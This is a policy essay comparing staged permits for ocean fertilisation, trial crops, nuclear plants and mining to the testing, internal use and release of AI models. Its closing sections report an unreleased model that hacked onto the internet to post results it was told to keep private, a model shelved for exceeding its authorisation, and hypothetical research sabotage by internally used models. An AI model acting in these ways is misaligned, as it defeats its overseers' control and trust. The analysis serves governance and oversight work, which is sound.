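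The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996 restrict dumping at sea. In 2008 their parties agreed that both treaties covered ocean fertilisation. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), the parties distinguished research, which may fall outside the definition of dumping if it meets certain requirements, from deployment, which counts as dumping and should not be allowed. In 2010 the parties adopted a framework for assessing whether a project is really research.

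A 2013 amendment to the Protocol would make the distinction binding. Under its text in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), governments could not allow anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed kind of marine geoengineering unless the list provides for a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, and it can get a permit only if it is "legitimate scientific research".

The amendment sets several tests for research:

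- The project must aim to add to scientific knowledge, and its proposers must explain why they could not get the results another way.
- They must justify its scale, duration and location, and describe the methods in enough detail for other scientists to review.
- The money for the whole programme must be available before work starts.
- The proposers must commit to publishing in peer-reviewed journals and have a plan for making the data public.
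- Economic interests must not influence the design, conduct or outcome.

The last test comes with a rule that nobody should profit directly from the experiment or its outcomes. A shipowner can still charge for carrying the equipment, and a scientist who patents a technique may earn money from it later. A company that sold carbon credits for the carbon dioxide its experiment removed would almost certainly break the rule, since the credits would come directly from the outcome. The rule is less clear for a start-up that sells nothing during the trial but needs a good result to raise money from investors.

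The financial rule is an unusual way to separate research from deployment. A tonne of iron has the same effect on plankton whether a university or a company pours it, but the rule depends on what the operator gains from the activity, which contracts and accounts can help to show. It also removes one reason to make an experiment bigger than the science requires. However, it excludes some of the organisations most willing to pay for trials, and leaves some trials to governments and charities.

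A research permit also has to account for researchers not knowing exactly what an experiment will do. The amendment directs governments to drop a proposal if they lack enough information to determine its likely effects. Read strictly, this could prevent the experiments that would supply the missing information. The amendment allows some uncertainty by requiring an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the expected effects within the site and beyond it that monitoring can show to be false. Researchers measure conditions before they start, monitor the site and compare the results with the hypothesis. Contingency plans must cover what happens if the hypothesis is wrong, which may include stopping the experiment.

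Even a perfect result from an ocean fertilisation experiment gives nobody the right to deploy the technique. The experimenter can't apply for that right either, because the list contains no permit for deployment and the parties would have to amend it to create one. A project therefore has to be justified by what researchers can learn from it, and a national authority cannot let a successful experiment become a commercial operation. Antarctica's ban on mining similarly allows research but not extraction.

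However, the amendment does not set a maximum size for an experiment. A government willing to accept a weak scientific justification could approve a very large one, or a long series of smaller ones. Under the amendment, governments are to minimise pollution, seek consent from affected countries and consider advice from independent experts. They may also consider the cumulative effect of repeated projects. None of these provisions lets an outside body veto the permit.

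The amendment is not in force. It takes effect 60 days after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties accept it (PortNews, 2013). The Protocol had 43 parties in 2013 and now has 55, which has raised the number of acceptances needed from 29 to 37. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) lists nine: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* listed the same nine in August 2026, the latest from May 2025. The parties have drawn up a work plan to speed up acceptance, according to the IMO.

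Until then the 2008 and 2010 resolutions remain in place, but they lack the binding force that the amendment would have. Dixon reports that many countries worry about private projects that seek carbon credits, may not have permits and may not share their science. The rule on financial gain was meant to cover such projects. The parties are also debating whether they can add techniques to an amendment that has not yet taken effect.

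The parties have kept developing the rules for research in the meantime. In October 2026 they adopted assessment frameworks for ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances to seawater, and sinking plant matter. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that the parties want more research before they can consider anything beyond the research stage. That wording leaves open the possibility of deployment permits one day, but gives no assurance of one to anyone running an experiment now.

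### LL601 rice

All of these rules depend on trials staying within their limits. In the United States, a variety of rice not approved for sale spread from its trials into the food supply and went undetected for years.

LL601 was a long-grain rice that Aventis CropScience had modified to survive the herbicide glufosinate. The company grew it in field trials between 1998 and 2001 and then dropped it. Deregulation by the US Department of Agriculture would have let farmers grow the rice freely, but the company never requested it. Bayer took on responsibility for the rice when it bought Aventis CropScience in 2002. As far as anyone knew, the rice was no longer in use.

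In January 2006 a customer of Riceland Foods, an Arkansas farmers' cooperative, found traces of genetically modified material in American rice. Riceland took its own samples that spring and found more. Bayer identified the material as LL601 and told the department on 31 July, and the Agriculture Secretary announced the discovery on 18 August. By then the rice was in commercial supplies across the southern rice belt, almost five years after the last trial.

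American officials said the traces posed no health concern, because regulators had already assessed the protein that made the rice tolerant to the herbicide. But Japan suspended imports of American long-grain rice, the EU demanded tests on shipments, and prices fell.

Bayer applied for deregulation in August, although it said it had no plans to sell LL601. The department granted it on 24 November, reasoning that LL601 closely resembled two other herbicide-tolerant rice lines it had deregulated in 1999. Neither of those lines had ever gone on sale.

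The scientific case for this was fairly good, and the department might have made the same decision if Aventis had applied in 2001, when refusal was still a practical option. By 2006 the rice was already mixed into grain stores and seed supplies, in traces that farmers could not see or remove. Refusing would have left farmers handling a regulated plant without permission, with no practical way to comply. An escape can force an authority to decide on general use at a time it did not choose, when refusal can no longer achieve much. Consumer groups objected that approving a crop because it had escaped rewarded the company for losing control of it.

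A few months later, in early 2007, tests found another unapproved Bayer rice, LL604, in a commercial seed variety called Clearfield 131. The department told farmers not to use the seed. Growers and the seed company lost money, but the department did not have to approve LL604, because planting had not yet begun in most places.

Deregulating LL601 also did little to help exporters, since a decision in Washington did not bind European or Japanese regulators. Thousands of farmers sued Bayer for their losses. In 2010 an Arkansas jury awarded one group about $48 million, most of it in punitive damages. In July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle with about 11,000 growers, or roughly $68,000 each on average. The department took no enforcement action against the company.

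In a 14-month investigation, the department traced LL601 to Cheniere, a conventional variety developed at Louisiana State University's rice research station, which had also hosted LL601 trials. But it could not establish whether pollen had carried the trait between plots or someone had mixed the seed. Some of the evidence investigators needed no longer existed, because nobody had expected to need it after the trials ended. When the department closed the case in October 2007, it proposed that developers keep better records and retain samples of what they grow.

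For most modified crops, a developer did not need a full permit to run a trial. It notified the department, undertook to meet general containment standards and could usually begin within about a month. In December 2005, eight months before the LL601 announcement, the department's inspector general reported that officials lacked basic information about the trials they authorised, in some cases including exactly where the crops were growing or what had happened to them after the harvest. Officials also let trials begin under the notification procedure without reviewing developers' written containment plans. The audit did not examine how LL601 escaped, but the weaknesses it described would have made an escape hard for the department to detect.

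In November 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted six known unauthorised releases of modified crops since 2000, including both Bayer varieties. It found no evidence that they had harmed anyone's health, though some had caused large financial losses. It expected more releases, and it criticised the three responsible agencies for having no coordinated programme to monitor modified crops after they reached the market.

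Better containment would reduce escapes from field trials, but regulators can also prepare for those that still happen. In June 2006, shortly before the LL601 announcement, the Food and Drug Administration invited developers to submit a safety evaluation of any new protein in a food crop while the crop was still in trials, so that it would know early whether a trace in the food supply would be dangerous. Like the temporary residue limit for an experimental pesticide, this moves part of the decision on general use to the trial stage, without giving the developer permission to sell the crop. Because the evaluation is voluntary, developers have less reason to submit one when their data is worrying.

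## Does permission for the first stage create pressure to grant the second?

An authority may be legally free to refuse the second permission, but events can make refusal hard, as happened after LL601 rice escaped from its trials. Refusal can also be hard if the company has spent so much under the first permission that refusing the second looks wasteful, or if it has a legal claim to the second. The authority may also have examined each stage so narrowly that it never considered the whole project.

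### What it costs to release a model that failed

The earlier calculations assumed a test that never fails a safe model. Real tests pass some unsafe models and fail some safe ones, and an authority under pressure may give way in only some cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a model is worth +100 if it is safe and −400 if it is not, and that one model in four is unsafe. A test costs 5 and fails 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

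Of 1,000 models, 750 are safe and 250 are unsafe. The test passes 675 safe models and 50 unsafe ones, and fails 75 safe models and 200 unsafe ones. The average value per model depends on what the authority does with the 275 models that fail.

| What the authority does | Average value per model |
|---|---|
| Releases every model untested | −25 |
| Refuses every model untested | 0 |
| Tests, and refuses every failure | +42.5 |
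| Tests, and releases half of the failures at random | +6.25 |
| Tests, and releases all of the failures | −30 |

Releasing every model that fails the test lowers the average by 72.5. The test stops being worth running once the authority releases about 59% of these models (42.5 ÷ 72.5), because refusing every model untested would then do better. In a country that does not control release, that threshold rises to about 93% (67.5 ÷ 72.5) if developers would otherwise release every model untested.

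Some releases after a failed test would be correct, since 75 of the 275 models that fail are safe. With these payoffs, the authority should release a model if it estimates the chance that the model is unsafe at below 20%, where the expected benefit (0.8 × 100) equals the expected harm (0.2 × 400). A model that has just failed has a 73% chance of being unsafe. A repeat test or a change to the model might lower that figure, but the developer's spending and the cost of a lawsuit do not affect it.

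### Money already spent

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, for permission to build one on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The reactor was a fast breeder, a fairly new type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The Commission's safety advisers were at best noncommittal about whether it would be safe to run, but the Commission issued a provisional construction permit that August. Three labour unions challenged the permit.

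The dispute was about how sure the Commission had to be, before construction, that the reactor would be safe to operate. The law required a company to get a construction permit, build the reactor and then apply for an operating licence. Before granting the licence, the Commission had to find that the public would have adequate protection. Its regulations set a lower standard for the construction permit, which required only reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at that site without undue risk. An appeal court held that the Commission had to make the full safety finding before issuing the construction permit.

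In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with the appeal court by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that reactor designs were changing quickly and that the company might solve some of the safety problems while building. The company had known all along that it was building at its own risk and might lose everything. The company and the government conceded that the Commission could not consider the investment when deciding on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

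Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought that the Commission had to settle the safety question before allowing construction. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", partly because no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same fear when Congress debated the law in 1954. Industry witnesses had complained of the opposite danger, that a company could build a reactor and then be unable to get a licence to run it, but Congress left that possibility in the law.

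This momentum can affect officials even when they follow every rule. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, produces benefits of 120 and carries an expected accident cost of 30. Before construction, the project is worth 120 − 100 − 30 = −10, and an official weighing costs and benefits should refuse it. After construction, the 100 has been spent whether or not the plant operates, so operating it is worth 120 − 30 = 90. The same official, reasoning correctly both times, would now approve it. A rule that limits the second decision to safety prevents this if officials follow it. But phrases such as "adequate protection" leave room for judgement, and an expensive finished plant may influence that judgement.

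Some evidence suggests that the Commission rarely refused a finished plant. Douglas dissented in *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a research reactor at Columbia University. He quoted a 1971 law review article that called the conversion of construction permits into operating licences "automatic" for nuclear power plants. Momentum could explain that record, but the Commission's staff could also have made companies fix their designs before the final decision. We cannot determine which explanation is right from the number of approvals alone.

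The later history of the Lake Erie plant, Fermi 1, is also ambiguous. According to the NRC's *Fermi*, the company filled the reactor's cooling system with liquid sodium in December 1960, six months before the Supreme Court ruled. Low-power tests began in 1963, and the high-power licence came in December 1965. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and two fuel assemblies started to melt. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, without any abnormal release of radioactivity, and it took almost four years to restart. Douglas cited the accident in 1974, but it doesn't show that the Commission granted the licence because of the money already spent. The accident happened during one of the gradual increases in power that the majority had relied on, and this gradual approach may have limited the damage.

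### A finished plant that never opened

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island looks like the best evidence against Douglas. The Long Island Lighting Company finished and tested the plant, then gave it up without ever selling power from it. *Shoreham nuclear plant construction completed*, by LIPA, the state authority that later took over the plant, gives an original estimate of $65 million and a final cost of nearly $5.5 billion.

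New York State and Suffolk County refused to help plan an evacuation of the area around the plant. Federal rules required an evacuation plan before the plant could run at full power, but not before tests at up to 5% of full power. In 1985 Governor Mario Cuomo and the county asked a court to halt the tests. They argued that the tests would make the reactor radioactive for nothing if the plant never received a full-power licence.

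In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop the tests. The judges accepted that irradiating the reactor was irreversible but thought the likely harm was too small to justify a halt. It was uncertain whether the plant would eventually open, and the judges did not assume that it would. They also gave no weight to the money the utility had spent on experts and nuclear material for the tests before it had a licence to run them, which they treated as a risk the utility had chosen to take.

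The court therefore kept the two permissions separate, but it left the opponents without a remedy. In March 1987, it dismissed their full challenge to the tests as moot because the utility had already run them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987).

Shoreham also received the second permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, changed its rules in late 1987 to let utilities write their own evacuation plans and assume that state and local governments would cooperate in a real emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reports that the commissioners then voted 4 to 0 for a full-power licence, which they issued in April 1989.

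The utility never used the licence. That February it had agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1, in exchange for ten years of annual electricity rate increases. The NRC's *Shoreham Nuclear Power Station License Transfer* (1992) confirms that the contract barred the utility from ever operating the plant. Richard Kessel, who chaired LIPA, later told the Long Island Press that, without the deal, the plant would have operated commercially.

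Shoreham therefore shows that a huge investment does not guarantee that a plant will open, but it is weak evidence that a regulator can resist the pressure such an investment creates. The NRC removed the obstacle to a licence after the utility had built the plant. It had a reasonable argument, since a county could otherwise veto a federal licence by refusing to plan for emergencies, but Douglas would also have predicted the change. The state stopped the plant by buying it, which it did outside the licensing process.

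The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards* estimates that the tests used only about as much fuel as two days at full power, but LIPA still had to dismantle a contaminated reactor. Lochbaum's *Fission Stories #74* (2012) puts the estimated cost of decommissioning at nearly $1 billion. Other accounts give about $186 million, and the two figures probably count different things. The utility agreed to cover LIPA's costs, and the state's utility regulator committed to letting it recover them, so electricity customers were likely to pay much of the bill.

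The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that more than 100 other American plants had been cancelled since work on Shoreham began, none of them after generating tests had started. Companies were evidently willing to abandon expensive projects during construction, so the lack of later cancellations fits the idea that momentum grows as a project nears completion. It may also mean that a plant that reaches testing has already survived most of the reasons for cancelling it.

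### A promise to convert the licence

A government can still refuse the second permission, but it may have to compensate an investor who relied on its promise.

Tethyan Copper Company, a joint venture between Chile's Antofagasta and Canada's Barrick Gold, explored a large copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. Its local subsidiary applied for a mining lease on 15 February 2011, and the province refused later that year. Tethyan says it had invested more than $220 million by then, according to Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages to Tethyan Copper* (2019). The company brought a claim under the Australia-Pakistan investment treaty, and the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, administered the case.

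IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET, expropriation, non-impairment obligations* (2019) reports that the tribunal found the refusal to grant Tethyan a mining lease had frustrated the company's legitimate expectations and lacked due process. Tethyan expected to be able to convert its exploration licence into a mining lease if it met routine government requirements. The tribunal attributed this expectation to the combination of the joint venture agreement with the province, the province's mineral rules and assurances from officials, not to the exploration licence alone.

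Pakistan replied that the joint venture agreement was void, as its own Supreme Court had held, but the tribunal rejected this. IISD notes that the Supreme Court had relied on Balochistan's breaches of its own laws, not on anything Tethyan had done, and that Pakistan had not raised the problem when it negotiated a further agreement in 2006. The tribunal also held the national government responsible for the province's actions, so a local official's careless promise can cost the national government a lot of money.

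In July 2019 the tribunal awarded Tethyan $4.087 billion in damages, $1.753 billion in interest and about $62 million in costs, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), the law firm that represented the company. The damages alone were more than 18 times the $220 million Tethyan had spent on exploration, because the tribunal valued the mine the company was not allowed to build instead of refunding that spending.

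The mine is now going ahead under a 2022 settlement between Pakistan and the companies. Barrick received half of the revived Reko Diq project and the right to develop the deposit, while Antofagasta took a payment and left. Pakistan had other reasons to want a mine, but the award of several billion dollars against it added another.

### A right to the next permit

Rockhopper Exploration, a British company, made a similar claim against Italy over Ombrina Mare, an oil field in the Adriatic. Its Italian subsidiary held an exploration permit, had found oil and had applied for a production concession. In August 2015 the authorities approved the project's environmental assessment. That December, parliament banned new oil and gas projects within 12 nautical miles of the coast, and early in 2016 the economic development ministry refused the concession.

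In August 2022 an ICSID tribunal found that Italy had expropriated Rockhopper's investment in breach of the Energy Charter Treaty, and awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. The tribunal relied on a right under Italian law, whereas the Tethyan tribunal had relied on an expectation. The Rockhopper tribunal reasoned that a company that had discovered oil under an exploration permit and had its environmental approval was entitled to the production concession, and that the ministry no longer had discretion to refuse. It concluded that Italy had taken a right Rockhopper already owned, although the ministry had never issued the concession.

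An ICSID committee annulled the whole award in June 2025 because one of the three arbitrators had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. The annulment ended Italy's obligation to pay under that award. The committee did not decide whether the tribunal had been right about the concession, so its decision does not establish that a government may refuse a company in Rockhopper's position without paying compensation. ICSID's rules allow a company to bring the same dispute before a new tribunal.

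Neither tribunal held that letting a company explore obliges a government to let it produce. In both cases, an agreement or the law had already narrowed the second decision. NOAA entitles an eligible explorer to a seabed mining permit, which creates a similar risk. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission warned in writing that the Lake Erie reactor's construction permit was provisional and did not commit the Commission to anything. Investors accepted such terms. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that by 1961 the Commission had granted nine provisional permits for experimental power reactors under the same procedure.

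Compensation also changes which models an authority would release. In the worked example, the authority should release a model only if the chance of danger is below 20%. Suppose that refusal would oblige the government to pay the developer 100, the full value of a safe release, and that officials count this payment as a loss. They would then prefer release whenever the chance of danger was below 40%, because at 40% the expected value of release is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −100, the same as the payment. For society as a whole, the payment only moves money from taxpayers to the developer, so the threshold should stay at 20%.

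A model that has just failed its test has a 73% chance of being unsafe, which would still exceed either threshold. Compensation is more likely to affect borderline cases, such as a model that its developer has modified and retested with mixed results.

Developers still have a case for some legal protection. The Tethyan tribunal concluded that Balochistan had wanted the deposit for its own project, and a developer could reasonably fear that a government would use its test results to help a rival. But a right to a fair hearing and a reasoned decision would protect against much of this risk without promising the developer a release. If a government owes compensation, refunding the cost of the tests would put far less pressure on it than paying the value of a product it never approved.

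### Reviewing one stage at a time

The third kind of pressure begins before anyone has spent much or promised anything. An authority that reviews only the first stage can approve it because its effects are small, then discover that it has given up the power to prevent larger effects later.

This was the issue in *Conner v. Burford*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in 1988. In the early 1980s the US government sold more than 700 oil and gas leases covering about 1.3 million acres of two national forests in Montana, without preparing an environmental impact statement. The agencies argued that a lease by itself disturbed nothing and that they would assess each well when a company proposed one.

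The court's answer depended on what the government could still refuse after selling a lease. Some leases barred the company from occupying the surface unless the government later agreed. The government could sell these without an impact statement because it had kept the power to prevent any damage. Other leases let it impose conditions on drilling but not forbid it. Selling those was an irreversible commitment, so the impact statement had to come first. The court accepted that the agencies could not know exactly where companies would drill, but held that they had to estimate the effects before committing themselves.

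The court was stricter under the Endangered Species Act, which required the wildlife agency to consider every stage from leasing to production for both kinds of lease. Animals such as grizzly bears need large areas of connected land, which a series of small approvals could break up even if no single approval appeared to matter. For example, if an agency allows any project that removes less than 5% of a habitat, it could approve ten wells that each remove 3%, for a total loss of 30%.

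A good argument against reviewing everything at the start is that most leases never lead to an oil field, so a full study of each one would mostly describe wells that nobody will drill. The Tenth Circuit accepted this argument in 1987, when it allowed a lease in a Wyoming forest without an impact statement. An early study also lacks the information that exploration would supply, which was the critics' objection to NOAA's joint application. An agency can instead estimate the total effect before granting the first permission and revise the estimate before deciding on the second, as long as it remains free to refuse the second.

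In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to limit what they study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a plan for an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had written an environmental impact statement of about 3,600 pages. A lower court wanted more analysis of the additional drilling the railway would encourage and of the effects of refining the oil elsewhere.

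All eight justices who took part sided with the Board. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should defer substantially to its decisions about which effects to study. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully reject the railway because of what other companies did with the oil.

The decision did not overrule *Conner*. A railway and an oil well are separate projects with separate regulators, while a lease and the wells drilled under it are stages of one project. But an agency that wants to describe its first stage narrowly can now expect more deference from courts. The amount of deference will depend on whether later judges treat a second stage as part of the same project or as a separate one.

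Testing a model and later releasing it look more like leasing land for oil and drilling on it than like building a railway that serves someone else's oil field. By the reasoning in *Conner*, an authority could approve a contained test without first assessing the release, provided it kept full power to refuse the release. It would still need to assess the combined risk of all the tests, because reviewing each application separately would miss how the risk accumulates. If each of 20 tests carried an independent 1% chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

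Shoreham's opponents complained of the reverse mistake. The plant's 1977 environmental statement did not consider that the plant might never run at full power, so the tests were justified partly by electricity it might never supply. The D.C. Circuit did not require a new statement, partly because the chance that full power would be refused changes constantly and the NRC might have had to recalculate it endlessly. An authority can avoid that problem by leaving the benefits of release out of its decision on a test. It would then approve the test only if what it expected to learn would be worth the risk even without a release.

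## How far do these models fit AI?

The comparison with mines, oil fields and trial crops works well for the decision to release a model, which an authority can base on test results. It works badly for the earlier stages. A deposit is in the ground whether or not anyone explores it, but a developer has to build an AI model before anyone can test it, so the hazard exists before the developer needs a test permit. A developer can also get much of a model's value by using it in-house, whereas a miner earns nothing from ore it has no right to extract.

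A simple copy of mining law would fail for AI, because a regime that controlled only testing and release would let a developer use a model internally with neither permission. Lawmakers could fix this by adding a rule for internal use, and they could handle updates with rules on retesting. But no test permit can deal with the hazard of creating the model, and test results will remain weaker evidence than geological samples. One clear advantage of AI is that testers can record, repeat and stop a run in ways that a plant breeder cannot.

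### The model comes before the permit

Refusing a mining company an exploration licence leaves the seabed undisturbed, but an AI developer refused a test permit still has the finished model on its servers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful model can harm other people before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and an agent can pursue unintended goals, possibly even during training.

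METR considers training less reversible than release in one respect. Cutting off access to a hosted model ends customers' misuse of it, but stopping a training run leaves the weights in place, where someone could steal them. The developer could delete the weights, but that would destroy something expensive, and an authority that can only refuse release cannot order the deletion.

The earlier calculations valued a refusal at 0, as if a refused model ceased to exist. Suppose instead that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing each refused model, and that a stolen dangerous model does the full damage of 200. With one model in ten dangerous, theft adds an expected loss of 1 per model (0.1 × 0.05 × 200), whether the authority uses an accurate test or refuses every model untested. The value of testing falls from 8 to 7, and the value of refusing everything falls from 0 to −1. Testing is still worth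 8 more, so the case for a separate decision on release still holds. The authority can reduce the loss from theft only by making developers guard the weights better or delete the models that fail.

An authority could act earlier by licensing training, but it would then have to decide without a model to test. Developers often look for precursor abilities, which are weaker skills that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the two may appear at the same time, or close enough that the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test. METR still wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. That is good advice for developers, but an authority would find it hard to enforce because it would be arguing with the developer about the abilities of a model that does not yet exist.

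### Theft and copying

A mining company that loses its licence leaves the deposit behind, but an AI model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and the developer may not notice. Someone can also reproduce part of a model's ability without the weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. *Scaling Securely*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says the White House and Congress have begun to respond to distillation attacks but have left gaps.

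Testing adds to the risk because outside testers need access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the model's internals and lets the tester retrain it. Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives a dishonest tester more to steal or misuse.

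Much of this can be fixed. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which testers can use some grey-box and white-box methods without holding the weights. Companies can also give testers accounts that expire automatically and log everything they do. Some of the privacy tools, though, are still too slow or awkward for large models. Because no precaution helps after a theft, an authority would have to check security before the test began.

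### Using a model without releasing it

A mining authority has strong leverage over an explorer because the explorer can't earn anything without its approval. An AI developer, by contrast, can gain from an unreleased model by using it to automate its own researchers' work. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes these researchers' talent as an AI company's scarcest and most valuable resource.

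Internal use weakens the threat of refusing release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 100 to its developer and has a safety problem that would cost 40 to fix. If internal use provides 10, release is worth the other 90, and the developer will pay for the fix to get approval. If internal use provides 70, release adds only 30, which is less than the fix costs, so the developer does better to keep the model in-house and leave the problem unfixed. Refusing release then protects the public from the product, but the company still uses the flawed model to write its software.

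Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where "collaborated" means it could do large parts of a task under close direction. It did not reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

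These figures are rough. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for producing comparable figures. The index also measures who did the work rather than how much faster the research went, so AI could lead a quarter of the tasks while researchers still waited weeks for experiments to finish.

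Even if the true share is half as large, a model that never reaches the public could do a substantial part of a company's research. The lack of full autonomy is only partly reassuring, because AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises an earlier Anthropic assessment for missing this possibility. The relevant skills have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time on the CORE-Bench benchmark, and that fifteen months later they had more or less mastered it. OpenAI also relies on internal use. Over six months, the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have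 people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

A model used this way could do damage that is hard to spot. In Transformer's examples, it changes a few numbers in an experiment, buries an inconvenient result or steers researchers towards dead ends. An employee could also use a version without safeguards to launch a cyberattack. METR also objects on political grounds that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, takes a similar position in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), which argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. The state laws on internal use set no minimum standard for how developers manage its risks.

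Environmental law is a better guide here than mining law. An experimental pesticide permit allows the product's use only in experiments, and a test permit could limit a model in the same way. Experiments would sometimes be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Suppose staff ask a model to repair a real fault in the company's software, partly to see whether it can. If they keep the repair, the test has also done useful work, just as the 2022 seabed trial brought up 3,000 tonnes of nodules. The authority could look at what happens to the output, and treat the model as in use if the company adds the code to its own systems. The ocean fertilisation rules draw a similar distinction based on what the operator gains from an experiment.

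A complete ban on internal use before release approval would go too far. Supervised work on real tasks shows how a model behaves over far more hours than any test could cover, and some of that work is safety research. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI-driven research and development went to safety, according to Mint. METR instead recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use. That would allow small, closely watched trials, but someone would still have to decide when use had become widespread.

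### Two models that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. Developers produce a base model in the first and largest stage of training, then train it further to make a finished assistant.

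The decision shows that a bad test result can stop a commercially important release. It also shows a difference from mining, where the ore stays in the ground when a mine is refused. A developer can train a rejected model further and submit it as the next candidate. Some of the old evidence still applies to that candidate. If testers found that the original model could write attack programs, the new one probably can too, even if the training has made it less willing. Evidence about whether the model stays within its instructions no longer applies, because the further training is meant to change that behaviour.

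An authority would therefore need to know when a new application is for a model descended from one that failed. Otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting versions until one passed by luck. In the earlier example, 80% of unsafe models failed the test. If retraining didn't make the model safe and each test result were independent, an unsafe model would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵).

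A different OpenAI case involved only internal use. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from use by its own staff. The model had instructions to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI recorded the misbehaviour, improved its safeguards and returned the model to internal use. An OpenAI employee said publicly that this was a good sign for safety, because the company had taken down a well-loved system even though doing so slowed its own progress.

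That is a fair point, and no law had required OpenAI to do it. But Transformer notes that OpenAI seems to have waited at least ten weeks to disclose the incident, and in the meantime had celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning the incident. OpenAI also decided by itself when the model was safe enough to use again. Customers and officials can see when a company puts a product back on sale, but they can't see that a model has returned to internal use unless the company tells them.

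### Why a test is weaker evidence than a drill core

A drill core is a piece of the deposit. The rock may be different a hundred metres away, but drilling more holes reduces that uncertainty, and the copper content does not depend on the geologist's skill. The result of an AI test, by contrast, depends heavily on the tester's effort. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with better supporting software.

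Testers often have little time to make that effort. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who also discuss evaluations lasting more than 20 working days. Longer tests would let evaluators design their own exercises, correct faulty ones and repeat surprising results, making them less likely to miss abilities or exaggerate a danger.

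Even a thorough test can be too easy to measure the full extent of a model's abilities. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its result for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what it could measure without new tasks, so the true figure could have been 17 hours or 50. A geologist who needs to drill deeper can get a longer drill, but evaluators have to invent harder tasks and check that people can do them, while developers continue to improve the models.

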